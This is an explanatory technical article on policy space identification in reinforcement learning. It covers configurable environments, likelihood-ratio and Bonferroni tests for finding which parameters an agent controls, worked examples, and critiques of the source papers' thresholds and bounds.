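# Policy space identification: finding out what an agent can perceive and do by changing its environment

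## What an agent can perceive and do, and why one environment may not show it

Policy space identification is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An observer watches an agent act and tries to work out what the agent can perceive, which actions it can take, and how it can make its actions depend on its perceptions. Together, these determine the agent's policy space, the set of all the ways it could behave. *Policy space identification in configurable environments* (Metelli, Manneschi and Restelli, 2021) sets out the main method, which combines a statistical test on the agent's behaviour with changes to the environment. The observer chooses these changes so that an ability the agent may have becomes worth using.

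An agent's behavior in one environment may not show what it can perceive. For example, an agent on a square grid whose goal is to reach the right edge steps right until it gets there, whatever row it started in. It behaves this way whether it cannot perceive its row or can perceive it but has no use for the information, so observing more episodes will not help distinguish the two cases. If the goal is moved to the upper right corner, both coordinates become relevant, as Metelli and colleagues point out, and an agent that can perceive its row has a reason to act on it.

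Placing the goal in the corner is a weak test of whether an agent perceives its row. If moves always succeed, an agent that perceives only its column can still take a shortest route by going right until the last column and then up. This strategy no longer works if the goal is halfway up the right edge. An agent in the last column must then go up if it is below the goal and down if it is above, so it needs to know its row. A new environment therefore tests for an ability only if the agent cannot do equally well without it.

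### Policies and expected return

The standard model for a task of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The model also includes a distribution μ over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much less later rewards count. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

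The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the average discounted sum of rewards over a run:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

When γ is close to 0, only the immediate reward matters, and when γ is close to 1, the agent will give up reward now for more later.

An optimal policy is one with the highest J among the policies available to the agent. For small problems with finitely many states, researchers usually let the agent choose among all policies that depend on the current state. For a robot with continuous sensors and motors, they have to restrict the choice to some family of policies, and in industrial settings they may also exclude certain behaviours for safety. Two agents with the same reward in the same environment can therefore have different optimal policies. On the grid with the goal halfway up the edge, the agent without a row sensor does worse than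 the agent with one, but its policy may still be the best available to it.

### Missing abilities as parameters fixed at zero

Metelli and colleagues describe each policy by a list of numbers, so that they can use statistics to find out what an agent can do. A vector θ of d real numbers specifies one policy π_θ, and the permitted vectors together define a candidate policy space (the papers say super-policy space), which the observer knows. The agent's own policy space lies somewhere inside it. Some of the d parameters are controllable, meaning the agent can change them as it learns. The others are uncontrollable and stay at zero.

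Zero may look like an arbitrary choice, but a small linear policy shows why it is often the natural one. Suppose a car has two sensor readings, its speed and its distance from the edge of the road, and two controls:

acceleration = θ₁ · speed + θ₂ · distance + noise

steering = θ₃ · speed + θ₄ · distance + noise

An agent with no distance sensor has θ₂ = θ₄ = 0, because its actions cannot depend on distance. An agent that cannot steer has θ₃ = θ₄ = 0, and its wheel only jitters around the straight-ahead position. An agent can also be limited in how it maps perception to action. If only θ₃ is fixed at zero, the agent perceives its speed and can steer, but its steering cannot depend on its speed.

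The same idea applies to a neural network with one hidden layer, where the sensor readings feed hidden units, which feed the actions. Metelli (2020) draws such a network, with three sensors and two actions, in his doctoral thesis, *Exploiting Environment Configurability in Reinforcement Learning*. If we assume four hidden units for illustration and ignore constant offsets, the network has 3 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 20 connection weights. Losing a sensor means setting its four outgoing weights to zero, and losing an action means setting its four incoming weights to zero. Losing a hidden unit removes five weights, three incoming and two outgoing. The agent then still has every sensor and action but can represent fewer ways of connecting them, which is the network's version of a mapping limit.

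The zeros do not always show which faculty is missing. In the car example, θ₂ = θ₄ = 0 fits an agent with no distance sensor, but it fits an agent whose sensor works and whose policy cannot use the reading equally well. The two agents have the same policy space, so observing their behaviour cannot distinguish them, and for most purposes the difference does not matter.

Setting parameters to zero correctly represents a missing action only if a zero output amounts to doing nothing, as it does for steering. It works badly for a choice among separate moves. The usual linear policy for that case, the Boltzmann policy, gives each move a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of the score, with the score of one reference move held at zero. Setting all of another move's weights to zero therefore makes that move exactly as likely as the reference move in every state, rather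 than removing it. Representing an agent that cannot move up would require pushing a weight towards minus infinity or defining a different candidate family. Metelli and colleagues note that their method extends easily to known fixed values other than zero, which covers many cases but does not seem to cover this one. The difficulty does not arise in their grid-world experiment, because the parameters that the agent may or may not control there belong to what it perceives.

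### Environments with adjustable settings

An ordinary MDP has one fixed environment, but the edge-and-corner example needs at least two. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, Mutti and Restelli, 2018), which predates the identification problem, proposed the Conf-MDP, a model for situations in which somebody can adjust part of the environment. The paper's examples include a driver who can change a car's tyres or stability settings, a teaching program that can vary the difficulty of its questions, and a supermarket that can rearrange its shelves. In the original definition, a Conf-MDP consists of an MDP without its transition model, a set P of available transition models, and a set Π of policies that the agent can use. Solving it means finding the transition model and policy that together give the highest expected return.

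At that stage, the purpose of configuring the environment was to help the agent reach higher final performance or learn faster. The first algorithm needed a finite set of states and actions and full knowledge of how the environment worked. Metelli, Ghelfi and Restelli (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Configurable Continuous Environments*, removed both requirements with an algorithm for policies π_θ and environments p_ω that each depend on a vector of parameters. They do not treat configuration as another of the agent's actions because changing the environment can be more expensive and more dangerous than changing a policy, and may happen on a different timescale. The agent may also not know that anyone is changing the environment, and only observe that it behaves differently.

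For identification, Metelli and colleagues revised the definition. A Conf-MDP became a family of MDPs, one for each configuration ω in a set Ω:

C_Ω = { M_ω = (S, A, p_ω, μ_ω, r, γ) : ω ∈ Ω }

Here S and A are the sets of states and actions. Unlike in the 2018 version, the starting distribution μ can change along with the transition model, the configurations must come from a parametric family, and the policy space is not part of the definition. This last change suits the new problem, in which the policy space is the unknown.

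The freedom to configure starting states matters more than one might expect. In the formula the reward function r carries no ω, so every configuration has the same reward, which seems to rule out moving the goal on the grid. The grid-world experiment gets around this by making the goal's position part of the state. Each episode begins with a random draw of the agent's cell and the target cell, and reward depends on whether the agent reaches the target. Moving the goal is then a change in the starting distribution, which the observer is allowed to make. (The thesis revises the definition again, giving the agent and the configurator separate reward functions, to cover cases like the supermarket, whose interests are not quite those of its customers.)

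The 2018 paper had noted that agents with different policy spaces may have different best environments, even for the same task. Metelli, Manneschi and Restelli (2019), in *Policy Space Identification in Configurable Environments*, the preprint of the journal paper, give the example of a track engineer who sets up a car for a particular driver. The engineer cannot change the road or the laws of physics, but can change things such as the tyres, the engine and the angle of the wings. The best set-up depends on the driver's skills, and may differ from the one that would suit an ideal driver. The engineer therefore needs to know what the driver can do, and may have to infer it from the driving alone. The same knowledge is useful in imitation, because a learner that copies an expert does better if it searches among the policies the expert could have been using.

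The preprint explicitly distinguishes two roles for configuration. One reason to identify an agent's policy space is to find a good configuration for the agent. Changing the configuration is also a way to identify the policy space. The same setting may not suit both purposes. For example, a car that reveals a driver's weaknesses may be a poor car to race.

The idea of configuring an environment to learn what an agent can perceive goes back at least to April 2019, when Manneschi wrote *Research Project Proposal* for an honours programme at the Politecnico di Milano. Manneschi (2019) argued that a fixed environment doesn't let us distinguish features the agent can't perceive from features it has no use for. His example was raising a car's maximum speed to find out whether the agent can perceive obstacles when it is going faster. The proposal defined the policy space by perception alone, and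 the September 2019 preprint added limits on action and on mapping. Metelli's thesis, dated 2020, gives the method a chapter. The journal *Machine Learning* received the manuscript in January 2020 and published it online in September 2021.

### What the observer has and what it wants

In the journal version the observer starts with the following:

- A record of states and of the actions the agent took in them. The agent's policy is optimal within its own policy space, though it may be worse than what an agent without those limits would do.
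- A known candidate policy space with d parameters, of which the agent controls some smaller, unknown number.
- Some power to change the configuration ω, after which the agent adapts its policy to the new environment.

From this it wants the set of controllable parameters.

Each of these requirements is demanding. The record must contain the true state, so an observer who wonders whether the agent perceives its row must be able to see the row. The method cannot find an ability that the candidate space leaves out. And the agent must have learned well, because a useful parameter that it never learned to use looks the same as one it lacks. Metelli and colleagues acknowledge that real agents are usually only close to optimal. They point out that the set recovered from such an agent is still enough to represent a nearly optimal policy, but may omit parameters that a fully optimal agent would need.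 That guarantee seems reasonable for an observer who wants to reproduce the agent's performance, but less so for one who wants to know everything the agent could do.

Even when all three conditions hold, behaviour in one environment can show that the agent controls a parameter, but not that it doesn't. The observer compares how well the data are explained with and without the parameter. If this shows that the parameter is not zero, the agent controls it, up to statistical error. If the parameter appears to be zero, the agent may be unable to change it, or zero may simply be the best value in this environment. Each configuration therefore reveals only the controllable parameters whose best value there is not zero, and the observer has to combine results from several configurations. For example, the grid with the goal halfway up reveals a great deal about the row, while the right-edge grid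 reveals nothing about it. In Manneschi's example, an observer who cannot raise the car's top speed would have to leave the question about fast driving open, however long the record of slow driving.

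## Listing the possible abilities and testing which ones the behaviour requires

The observer first lists every ability the agent might have, as parameters of the candidate policy space. In the car-driving simulator that Metelli and colleagues use, the list consists of the car's speed and four sensors that measure the distance to the edge of the road at different angles.

Other lists take more thought. In their minigolf task, the agent decides how hard to hit the ball, and it can perceive at most two quantities, the distance x to the hole and the friction f of the green. The candidate policies are linear in six features computed from these two:

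1, x, f, √x, √f, √(xf)

An agent that cannot perceive friction loses three of the six parameters, namely f, √f and √(xf), so the observer should note in advance which ones depend on which sense.

The entries in a list can also be narrower than whole senses. In a continuous version of the grid world, the candidate features are 50 overlapping patches of space, 25 for the agent's position and 25 for the goal's. In one run, the agent had every feature except those for a goal in the top two rows. A list with a single entry for "perceives the goal" could not have described this agent correctly. A finer list requires more tests, and each test then has to meet a stricter standard of evidence, for reasons explained below.

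### Which sets of parameters count as correct

Suppose the list has d parameters, and let I be some subset of them. Keeping only I means holding every other parameter at zero, which leaves a smaller family of policies. Metelli and colleagues call I correct for the agent's policy if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: the family that keeps only I contains the agent's policy.
- Necessity: if any single member of I is also held at zero, the remaining family no longer contains the agent's policy.

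Suppose the agent in the earlier car example, with its two sensor readings and two controls, drives like this:

acceleration = 0.8 · speed + 0 · distance + noise

steering = 0 · speed − 0.5 · distance + noise

With the parameters numbered θ₁ to θ₄ in reading order, the correct set is {1, 4}. The set {1} is not sufficient because it leaves the car without a steering response. The set {1, 2, 4} is sufficient but includes θ₂, which the policy doesn't need. Checking removals one at a time is enough, because removing more parameters only shrinks the family further.

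Some policies have more than one correct set. Suppose the list contains the distance to the left edge of the road, the distance to the right edge, and the width of the road, which is the sum of the two distances. An agent that slows down on narrow roads may perceive the width directly, or it may perceive both distances and give them equal weight. The sets {width} and {left, right} are both correct, though they differ in size, and the observer cannot find out which one describes the agent by watching it drive, whatever the road.

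This ambiguity disappears if the candidate family is identifiable, which means that no two parameter settings give the same policy. There is then exactly one vector θ behind the agent's behaviour. A sufficient set has to include every parameter that is nonzero in θ, because otherwise it could not reproduce the policy. A set with no superfluous members has to exclude every parameter that is zero in θ. Only one set does both:

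I = { i : θᵢ ≠ 0 }

Identifiability lets the observer check separately whether each parameter is zero, instead of having to work out which combinations of parameters could explain the behaviour.

### Removing redundant features before the test

For linear policies, identifiability depends mostly on whether the features are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The observer can ensure this in advance by dropping redundant features, as Metelli and colleagues recommend and do in their experiments with linear policies.

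The grid world needs this treatment. Its features are binary indicators, such as "the agent is in row 3". On a grid with five rows, the agent is always in exactly one row, so the five row indicators add up to 1. If the policy also has an intercept (a constant term in the score of a move), adding 2 to the intercept and subtracting 2 from all five row weights doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Metelli and colleagues avoid this redundancy by giving the last row and the last column no indicator. The agent is then in row 5 when the other four row indicators are all off.

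The moves have a similar redundancy, because adding the same amount to every move's score in a Boltzmann policy doesn't change any of the probabilities. The reference move's score is therefore fixed at zero.

Leaving out a row makes the answer unique, but the answer depends on which row the observer leaves out. Suppose the score for "up" is 2 in rows 1 to 4 and 0 in row 5. If row 5 is left out, the intercept is zero and the other four rows each need a weight of 2, so the correct set has four members. If row 1 is left out, an intercept of 2 and a weight of −2 on row 5 are enough, so the correct set has two members. Either way, the observer concludes that the agent perceives something about its row, but the two encodings give different answers about how much. If the agent's only vertical sense is a detector for row 5, the second encoding fits it exactly, while the first would lead the observer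 to credit it with telling four separate rows from the rest. It seems wise to choose the encoding with the suspected detectors in mind, or to draw conclusions only about whole groups of parameters, such as all those that concern the row.

Metelli and colleagues mention principal component analysis, which replaces the features with a smaller number of uncorrelated mixtures of them, as one way to remove dependent features. They do not discuss that a test on these mixtures can fail to reveal a missing ability. For example, if the mixtures are speed plus distance and speed minus distance, an agent that perceives only speed needs nonzero weights on both, so the test will not show that it lacks a distance sensor. If some of the original features are dropped instead, a zero weight on a remaining feature still indicates a missing ability.

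The features must also be independent across the states the agent visits. If the agent never enters row 4 during the recorded episodes, the indicator for that row is always off, and changing its weight doesn't affect how well the policy fits the record. Metelli and colleagues therefore use the Fisher information matrix to state the condition in terms of the distribution of recorded states.

### Comparing the fit with and without a parameter

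Once the list is clean, the observer can fit the full policy to the record. Estimates from a finite record are almost never exactly zero, even for parameters the agent cannot change, so the observer needs to know whether each estimate is further from zero than chance would explain.

A likelihood-ratio test answers this. The likelihood of a parameter vector θ is the probability it gives to the actions in the record, given the states in which the agent took them:

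L(θ) = π_θ(a₁|s₁) · π_θ(a₂|s₂) · … · π_θ(aₙ|sₙ)

The observer finds the highest likelihood in the full family and the highest likelihood in the family that keeps only I, and computes

λ_I = 2 · ( log max L in the full family − log max L keeping only I )

The full family contains the restricted one, so it always fits at least as well and λ is never negative. λ is near zero when the removed parameters contributed almost nothing to the fit, and large when the restricted family fits the record much worse.

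Consider an agent with two moves, "up" and a reference move, and a binary feature x that is on (x = 1) in some states and off (x = 0) in the others. The policy has an intercept θ₁ and a weight θ₂ on the feature:

P(up | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ₁ − θ₂x))

The observer records 100 choices with the feature off, of which 50 are "up", and 100 with the feature on, of which 65 are "up". In the full family, the best fit matches these rates, 0.50 and 0.65, with θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ ≈ 0.62, and its log-likelihood is −134.059. If θ₂ is zero, the policy has to use the same probability in both cases. The best fit is then the overall rate, 115 in 200 or 0.575, and the log-likelihood falls to −136.371. Twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods is 4.62.

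Whether 4.62 is a lot depends on how large λ tends to be for an agent that ignores the feature. Such an agent will rarely go up equally often in both cases, so the extra parameter will nearly always improve the fit a little. Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that if the restricted family contains the true policy, the distribution of λ approaches a chi-squared distribution as the record grows. Its degrees of freedom equal the dimension of the full family minus that of the restricted one, which is the number of parameters set to zero. The theorem needs some regularity conditions, which identifiable linear policies usually meet.

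A chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom is the sum of k squared standard normal variables, so its average is k. Each useless parameter therefore adds about 1 to λ on average. With one useless parameter, λ exceeds 3.84 in 5% of records and 7.88 in 0.5% of them. A value of 4.62 or more would occur in about 3% of records from an agent that ignores the feature.

### Testing one parameter at a time

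If the family is identifiable, the observer can use what Metelli and colleagues call the simplified identification rule:

1. Fit the full family to the record and note the highest likelihood.
2. For each parameter i from 1 to d, hold it at zero, fit all the others again, and compute λᵢ.
3. Credit the agent with parameter i if λᵢ is above the threshold c₁.

Step 2 has to refit the other parameters because some of them may compensate for the missing one, and the test should count only what they cannot compensate for.

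The threshold has to allow for the number of tests. An observer who runs 20 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false inclusion, should expect about one false inclusion if the agent controls nothing. The rule uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total error probability δ that the observer will accept equally among the d tests:

c₁ = the value that a chi-squared variable with 1 degree of freedom exceeds with probability δ/d

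The chance of at least one false inclusion is at most the sum of the chances of each one, so for a long record it is at most about δ.

The example has two parameters to test. If the observer accepts a total error probability of 0.01, each test gets 0.005 and the threshold is 7.88. For the intercept, λ₁ is zero, because the agent went up exactly half the time with the feature off, and an intercept of zero fits this perfectly. For the feature, λ₂ is 4.62. Both values are below the threshold, so the observer credits the agent with neither parameter, even though the agent went up noticeably more often when the feature was on.

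That outcome only reflects a shortage of evidence. If the observer records twice as many choices and the rates stay the same, at 100 in 200 and 130 in 200, both log-likelihoods double and so λ₂ doubles to 9.25. This is above 7.88, so the observer credits the agent with the feature. In a real record the rates would shift somewhat as the data grew, but λ tends to grow in proportion to the number of observations if the policy uses the parameter, and otherwise keeps fluctuating around 1.

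### Testing every subset

Without identifiability, the observer has to go back to the definition of a correct set and check it for all 2ᵈ subsets of the list, including the empty one. This is the combinatorial identification rule. In pseudocode that appears in the preprint, Metelli and colleagues go through the subsets in order of size, which is convenient because judging a set requires the results for the sets that are one member smaller:

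1. Fit the full family to the record and note the highest likelihood.
2. For each subset I, starting with the smallest, fit the family that keeps only I and compute λ_I.
3. Return I as a possible answer if λ_I is at or below its threshold, and if removing any single member of I gives a smaller set whose λ is above its own threshold.

The two parts of step 3 correspond to sufficiency and necessity. The rule may return several sets, as it should when several are correct.

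The Bonferroni correction now divides δ by 2ᵈ. Metelli and colleagues set the threshold at a chi-squared value with l degrees of freedom, where l is the number of parameters in I, the ones the observer keeps. This formula appears in both the preprint and the journal version, but it contradicts Wilks's theorem, which both versions state correctly. The degrees of freedom should be d − l, the number of parameters set to zero.

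The conflict is clearest where the two rules overlap. Testing parameter i in the simplified rule is the same as testing the set that keeps everything except i in the combinatorial rule. According to a footnote in the paper, the two statistics are equal, but the simplified rule uses 1 degree of freedom and the combinatorial rule as printed uses d − 1. With five parameters and a total error of 0.1 spread over 32 tests, Wilks's theorem gives a threshold of 8.7 for removing one parameter, while the printed formula gives 15.9. An observer using the printed formula would therefore miss abilities when the agent uses most of the listed ones.

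When the agent uses little of the list, the test errs in the opposite direction. For the empty set, the printed formula gives zero degrees of freedom and therefore a threshold of zero, so any λ above zero rules out the empty set. The test would then credit some ability even to an agent that controls nothing and moves at random, unless the recorded frequencies happened to match the probabilities of its random choices exactly.

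The two-action example has four subsets. The thresholds below follow Wilks's theorem, with a total error of 0.01 divided among four tests.

| Parameters kept | λ, 200 choices | λ, 400 choices | Degrees of freedom | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 9.14 | 18.28 | 2 | 11.98 |
| intercept | 4.62 | 9.25 | 1 | 9.14 |
| feature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.14 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(That 9.14 appears both as a statistic and as a threshold is a coincidence.)

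With 200 choices, the empty set passes, since 9.14 is below 11.98. Every larger set then has an unnecessary member, so the rule returns only the empty set. With 400 choices, the empty set fails, and the set that keeps only the intercept narrowly fails. The set that keeps only the feature passes, and removing the feature leaves the empty set, which failed, so the rule returns {feature}. Both results agree with the simplified rule.

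With the printed thresholds, the empty set would have failed against a threshold of zero on the same 200 choices, and the rule would have returned both {intercept} and {feature}. The observer would then have concluded that the agent controls at least one of them, which the evidence does not support at the chosen error level. Anyone implementing the rule from either version of the paper should replace l with d − l. This correction does not affect the idea behind the rule.

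Even with correct thresholds, the combinatorial rule needs much more computation and data than the simplified rule. For 20 parameters, the simplified rule requires 20 restricted fits and the combinatorial rule requires 1,048,576. Each test is also stricter, because the observer divides the total allowed error among more tests. At a total error of 0.01, the threshold for removing a single parameter is 12.1 with 20 tests and 32.9 with one test per subset. Since λ grows roughly in proportion to the length of the record, the combinatorial rule needs about 2.7 times as much data to detect the same effect. Metelli and colleagues consider the number of tests alone enough to make the rule hard to use in practice.

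### Parameters that can stand in for each other

An observer might hope to save this expense by using the simplified rule anyway and accepting some inaccuracy. Metelli and colleagues show with a small case how badly this can go. Suppose two parameters are interchangeable. In the two-action example, this would happen if the agent had two sensors that always gave the same reading x and the observer listed both:

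score for "up" = θ₁ + θ₂x + θ₃x

Only the sum θ₂ + θ₃ affects the agent's behaviour. When the observer holds θ₂ at zero, θ₃ can equal the whole sum and the fit is as good as before, so λ₂ is zero. By the same reasoning, λ₃ is zero, and the simplified rule attributes neither sensor to the agent. Both statistics stay at zero however long the record is, even if the agent goes up every time the reading is on and never when it is off.

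The combinatorial rule handles this case correctly. Given enough data, it finds that the policy needs either sensor but not both, and it returns {2} and {3} as separate answers. Metelli and colleagues say that the pair is necessary although neither member is. This is true in the sense that the observer cannot drop both sensors, but the pair is not a correct set because it contains one more sensor than the policy needs.

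An observer who uses the simplified rule can check with one more fit whether the separate tests have missed something. After deciding which parameters to credit, the observer fits the family that keeps only those parameters and compares it with the full family. If the fit is much worse, the credited parameters do not explain the behaviour, and some parameter on the list must be able to substitute for another. In the record of 400 choices, listing the feature twice leads the simplified rule to credit nothing. Comparing the family that keeps no parameters with the full family gives a λ of 18.28, far above what chance would produce. Metelli and colleagues do not include this check in their rule, and it does not identify which parameters are interchangeable.

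Another partial remedy is to test sensors together. If the observer suspects that two sensors carry the same information, a single test can hold both at zero. The result indicates whether the behaviour requires that information, but not which sensor supplies it.

### The two rules compared on a driving task

The car-driving experiment compares the two rules in a setting where identifiability may fail. The agent has to reach the end of a road quickly without leaving it, and it controls acceleration and steering. Four sensors, angled 30 and 45 degrees to the left and right of straight ahead, measure the distance to the edge of the road. The agent has access to its speed and to the two sensors on one side of the car. The observer lists the speed and all four sensors as candidates and has to find out which of the five the agent uses.

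The policy adds random noise to the average acceleration and steering set by a neural network with one hidden layer of eight neurons. Such a network is never fully identifiable, because swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the policy. Metelli and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing inputs rather than individual weights. This also keeps the number of tests manageable, at 5 for the simplified rule and 2⁵ = 32 for the combinatorial rule. For each rule, they divide a total error probability of 0.1 by the number of tests, and they repeat the experiment 100 times for each length of record.

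The simplified rule identifies the agent's inputs correctly more often when there are few episodes, but the combinatorial rule does better when there are many, and its accuracy approaches 100%. The combinatorial rule's weaker results with few episodes are expected from its stricter tests. Each test has an error allowance of 0.003, compared with 0.02 for the simplified rule, so it needs more evidence to rule out a set that is too small.

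Metelli and colleagues explain the simplified rule's weakness on long records by pointing out that a neural network can represent the same policy in several ways, so testing one input at a time may lead to the wrong set. The design of the track suggests how this could happen. The track is a single stretch of road with constant curvature, and if its width is also constant, the car's position across the road and the direction it is facing determine all four sensor readings over most of its length. The two sensors that the agent lacks therefore carry much of the same information as the two it has. When the observer removes one of the agent's sensors from the fit, the network can partly reconstruct the missing reading from the others. The sensors are nearly interchangeable, though not in the strict sense of the previous example.

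Imperfect fitting may also have contributed. The theory assumes that the observer finds the highest likelihood in each family, which is easy for linear policies and hard for neural networks. The fits in this experiment stopped after at most 200 steps of gradient-based optimisation. If a fit falls slightly short of the best one, λ includes the shortfall per observation multiplied by the length of the record, so the shortfall matters more as the record grows. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of redundant sensors.

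The thresholds may also be wrong. Removing a sensor sets eight weights to zero, so Wilks's theorem, as far as it applies to such a network, gives the test 8 degrees of freedom. At an error allowance of 0.02, the threshold is then 18.2, compared with 5.4 for 1 degree of freedom. Metelli and colleagues report the error allowances but not the degrees of freedom they used. If they used 1, false inclusions would be more frequent than intended, whatever the length of the record. The mistake in the printed combinatorial formula would probably have had little effect here, because the correct set keeps three of the five inputs and removes two, and confusing those two numbers changes its threshold only moderately.

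The experiment supports testing all the subsets when the list has only a handful of sensors that may overlap and the record is long. A longer list has too many subsets for the combinatorial rule to be feasible, so the observer has to remove the redundancy beforehand and test one parameter at a time.

### The Bayesian alternative

Both rules rely on the best-fitting parameters in each family. A Bayesian observer would average over all of them. This observer starts with a prior distribution, which states how plausible each parameter value is before any data come in, and computes the average likelihood of the record under each hypothesis. The ratio of the two averages is the Bayes factor:

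B = (average likelihood if θᵢ may differ from zero) / (average likelihood if θᵢ is zero)

Metelli and colleagues see two advantages in this approach. First, the observer can use the prior to include what they already know about the agent. Second, if the observer has prior probabilities for the two hypotheses, the Bayes factor converts them into probabilities given the data, which a likelihood-ratio test cannot do. A Bayes factor can also support the hypothesis that a parameter is zero, whereas such a test can only fail to reject it.

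They leave the approach for future work because so much depends on the prior. The priors that make the averages easy to compute are usually not the right ones, and a wrong prior biases the test. The first record in the two-action example, with 50 and 65 "up" choices in 100, shows how much the prior can matter. If the prior for θ₂ is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the feature probably has a modest effect if it has any, and a normal approximation gives a Bayes factor of about 2.8 in favour of the agent using the feature. With a standard deviation of 10, most of the prior weight falls on enormous effects that the record rules out, and the Bayes factor is about 3.5 in favour of the agent not using it, even though such a wide prior may look like a cautious way to express ignorance.

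## How many observations the test needs and when its guarantees fail

In the two-action example, the observer credited the agent with nothing after 200 choices and with the feature after 400. In both records, the agent went up at rates of exactly 0.50 and 0.65. If these are instead the agent's probabilities of going up, the observed rates will vary between records, so an observer with 400 choices may still miss the feature and one with 200 may find it. To decide how long to watch, the observer needs to know how likely each kind of error is.

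Metelli and colleagues define both errors for the rule as a whole:

- α, the probability of a false inclusion, is the chance that the rule selects at least one parameter outside the correct set.
- β, the probability of a missed ability, is the chance that the rule leaves out at least one parameter in the correct set.

The correct set contains only the parameters that are nonzero in the agent's policy, so an ability that the agent has but doesn't use in this environment does not count towards β, however long the record is.

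These definitions are stricter than those in the preprint, where Metelli and colleagues used the same letters for the expected fraction of parameters that the rule gets wrong. If an agent uses ten parameters and the rule misses each with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the expected fraction is 0.1 but the chance of missing at least one is 0.65. The grid-world graphs show fractions in both versions of the paper, so low curves do not mean that the rule usually recovers the whole set.

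### The chance of finding an ability

For a parameter that the agent doesn't use, λ behaves approximately like the square of a standard normal variable. For one that it does use, the normal variable has a mean above zero, and λ approximately follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution. That gives

chance of crediting the parameter ≈ P( |Z + √(2ng)| > √c₁ )

Here Z is a standard normal variable, n is the number of observations and c₁ is the threshold. The likelihood gap g is the average log-likelihood lost per observation when the parameter is held at zero and the other parameters are refitted. The approximation is standard, but Metelli and colleagues don't use it.

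For the feature in the example, g is 0.01156 and c₁ is 7.88, so √c₁ is 2.81.

| Recorded choices | √(2ng) | Chance of crediting the feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 2.15 | 0.26 |
| 400 | 3.04 | 0.59 |
| 800 | 4.30 | 0.93 |

So the observer who found the feature after 400 choices had only slightly better than even odds of doing so.

The gap depends on how strongly the agent responds to the feature. If the agent went up 55% of the time with the feature on, rather than 65%, the observer would need about 7,400 choices for the same 0.93 chance. The gap also depends on how often the feature varies. With the original rates but the feature on in only a tenth of the recorded states, the observer would need about 2,200 choices for that chance.

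The number of candidate parameters matters much less. With 20 candidates instead of two, the threshold rises to 12.1 and the observer needs about 1,070 choices instead of 800, provided the extra candidates cannot substitute for the feature.

### The policies that the theory covers

Metelli and colleagues prove more general bounds for the simplified rule. These apply to linear policies from the exponential family, which have the form

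π_θ(a|s) = h(a) · exp( θ · t(s, a) − A(θ, s) )

The vector t(s, a) has one entry per parameter and describes how the features and the action combine. The term A makes the probabilities add up to 1, and h does not involve the parameters. In the two-action example, t is (1, x) for "up" and (0, 0) for the reference move, and A is log(1 + exp(θ₁ + θ₂x)), which gives the formula used earlier. Boltzmann policies with more moves also fit this form, as do Gaussian policies whose average action is a weighted sum of the features and whose noise has a fixed, known spread.

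The theory also needs a limit on how erratic the actions can be. Let t̄ be t minus its average under the policy in that state. The subgaussian condition is that, for every vector u,

E[ exp(u · t̄) ] ≤ exp( ½ ‖u‖² σ² )

The condition means that extreme values of t̄ are no more common than they would be for a normal variable with standard deviation σ. Boltzmann and Gaussian policies meet it if the features are bounded. The paper's general formula for Boltzmann policies gives σ² = 8 in the example, although a direct calculation shows that σ² = 0.5 is enough.

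The last ingredient is the Fisher information matrix, the average of t̄ multiplied by its own transpose:

F(θ) = E[ t̄ t̄ᵀ ]

It measures how quickly the policy's fit to the data gets worse as the parameters move away from their true values. Each eigenvalue gives the rate in one direction, and the smallest, κ (λ_min in the papers), corresponds to the combination of parameters that the data determine least well. If κ is zero, some change in the parameters has no effect on the behaviour, and the policy family may not be identifiable.

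In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.306 and 0.046 when the feature is on half the time. The second corresponds to raising the intercept while lowering the feature's weight, and it is smaller because these changes partly cancel when the feature is on. If the feature is on only a tenth of the time, the smaller eigenvalue drops to 0.020.

### The general bounds

Let θ̂ be the best-fitting parameter vector and κ̂ the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix computed from the recorded states, taken over all permitted θ. For n independent observations, Metelli and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

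‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ (σ/κ̂) · √( (2d/n) · log(2d/δ) )

The error in the parameters therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many observations. The difference in log-likelihood between θ̂ and the true θ shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, because the likelihood is nearly flat around its peak.

From this they derive bounds on the two errors, for a threshold c:

α ≤ 2d · exp( −c κ² n / (16 d² σ⁴) )

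β ≤ (2d − 1) · Σᵢ exp( −(gᵢ − c) κ ξ n / (16 (d − 1)² σ²) )

The sum runs over the parameters in the correct set, gᵢ is the likelihood gap of parameter i, and ξ is the smaller of 1 and κ/σ². The bounds require every gap to be at least c and κ̂ to be at least about a third of κ.

A higher threshold lowers the bound on α and raises the bound on β. A larger gap lowers only the bound on β, which is why Metelli and colleagues want environments in which the parameter matters a lot to the agent. A longer list or a smaller κ makes both bounds worse, and the number of observations needed grows roughly with the square of d and the inverse square of κ.

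### Two scales for the log-likelihood

The formulas are confusing to apply because the paper uses two scales. It first defines the log-likelihood as a sum over observations, but the proofs use an average. The chi-squared threshold of 7.88 applies on the summed scale. The 1/n rate holds only for the average, since the summed difference does not shrink as the number of observations grows.

If c is set to the chi-squared threshold of 7.88, the bounds never apply to the example, because the gap per observation is only 0.01156. No two-action policy can have a gap above log 2, or about 0.69. The consistent reading is that c is the threshold divided by n.

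The paper does not mention that doing so cancels the n in the exponent of the bound on α, so more data no longer improves the bound. Since κ cannot exceed σ², the bound for two parameters and a threshold of 7.88 is at least 3.5, which is useless because a probability is never above 1. Even in the most favourable case, the threshold would have to be above 88 for the bound to fall below 1.

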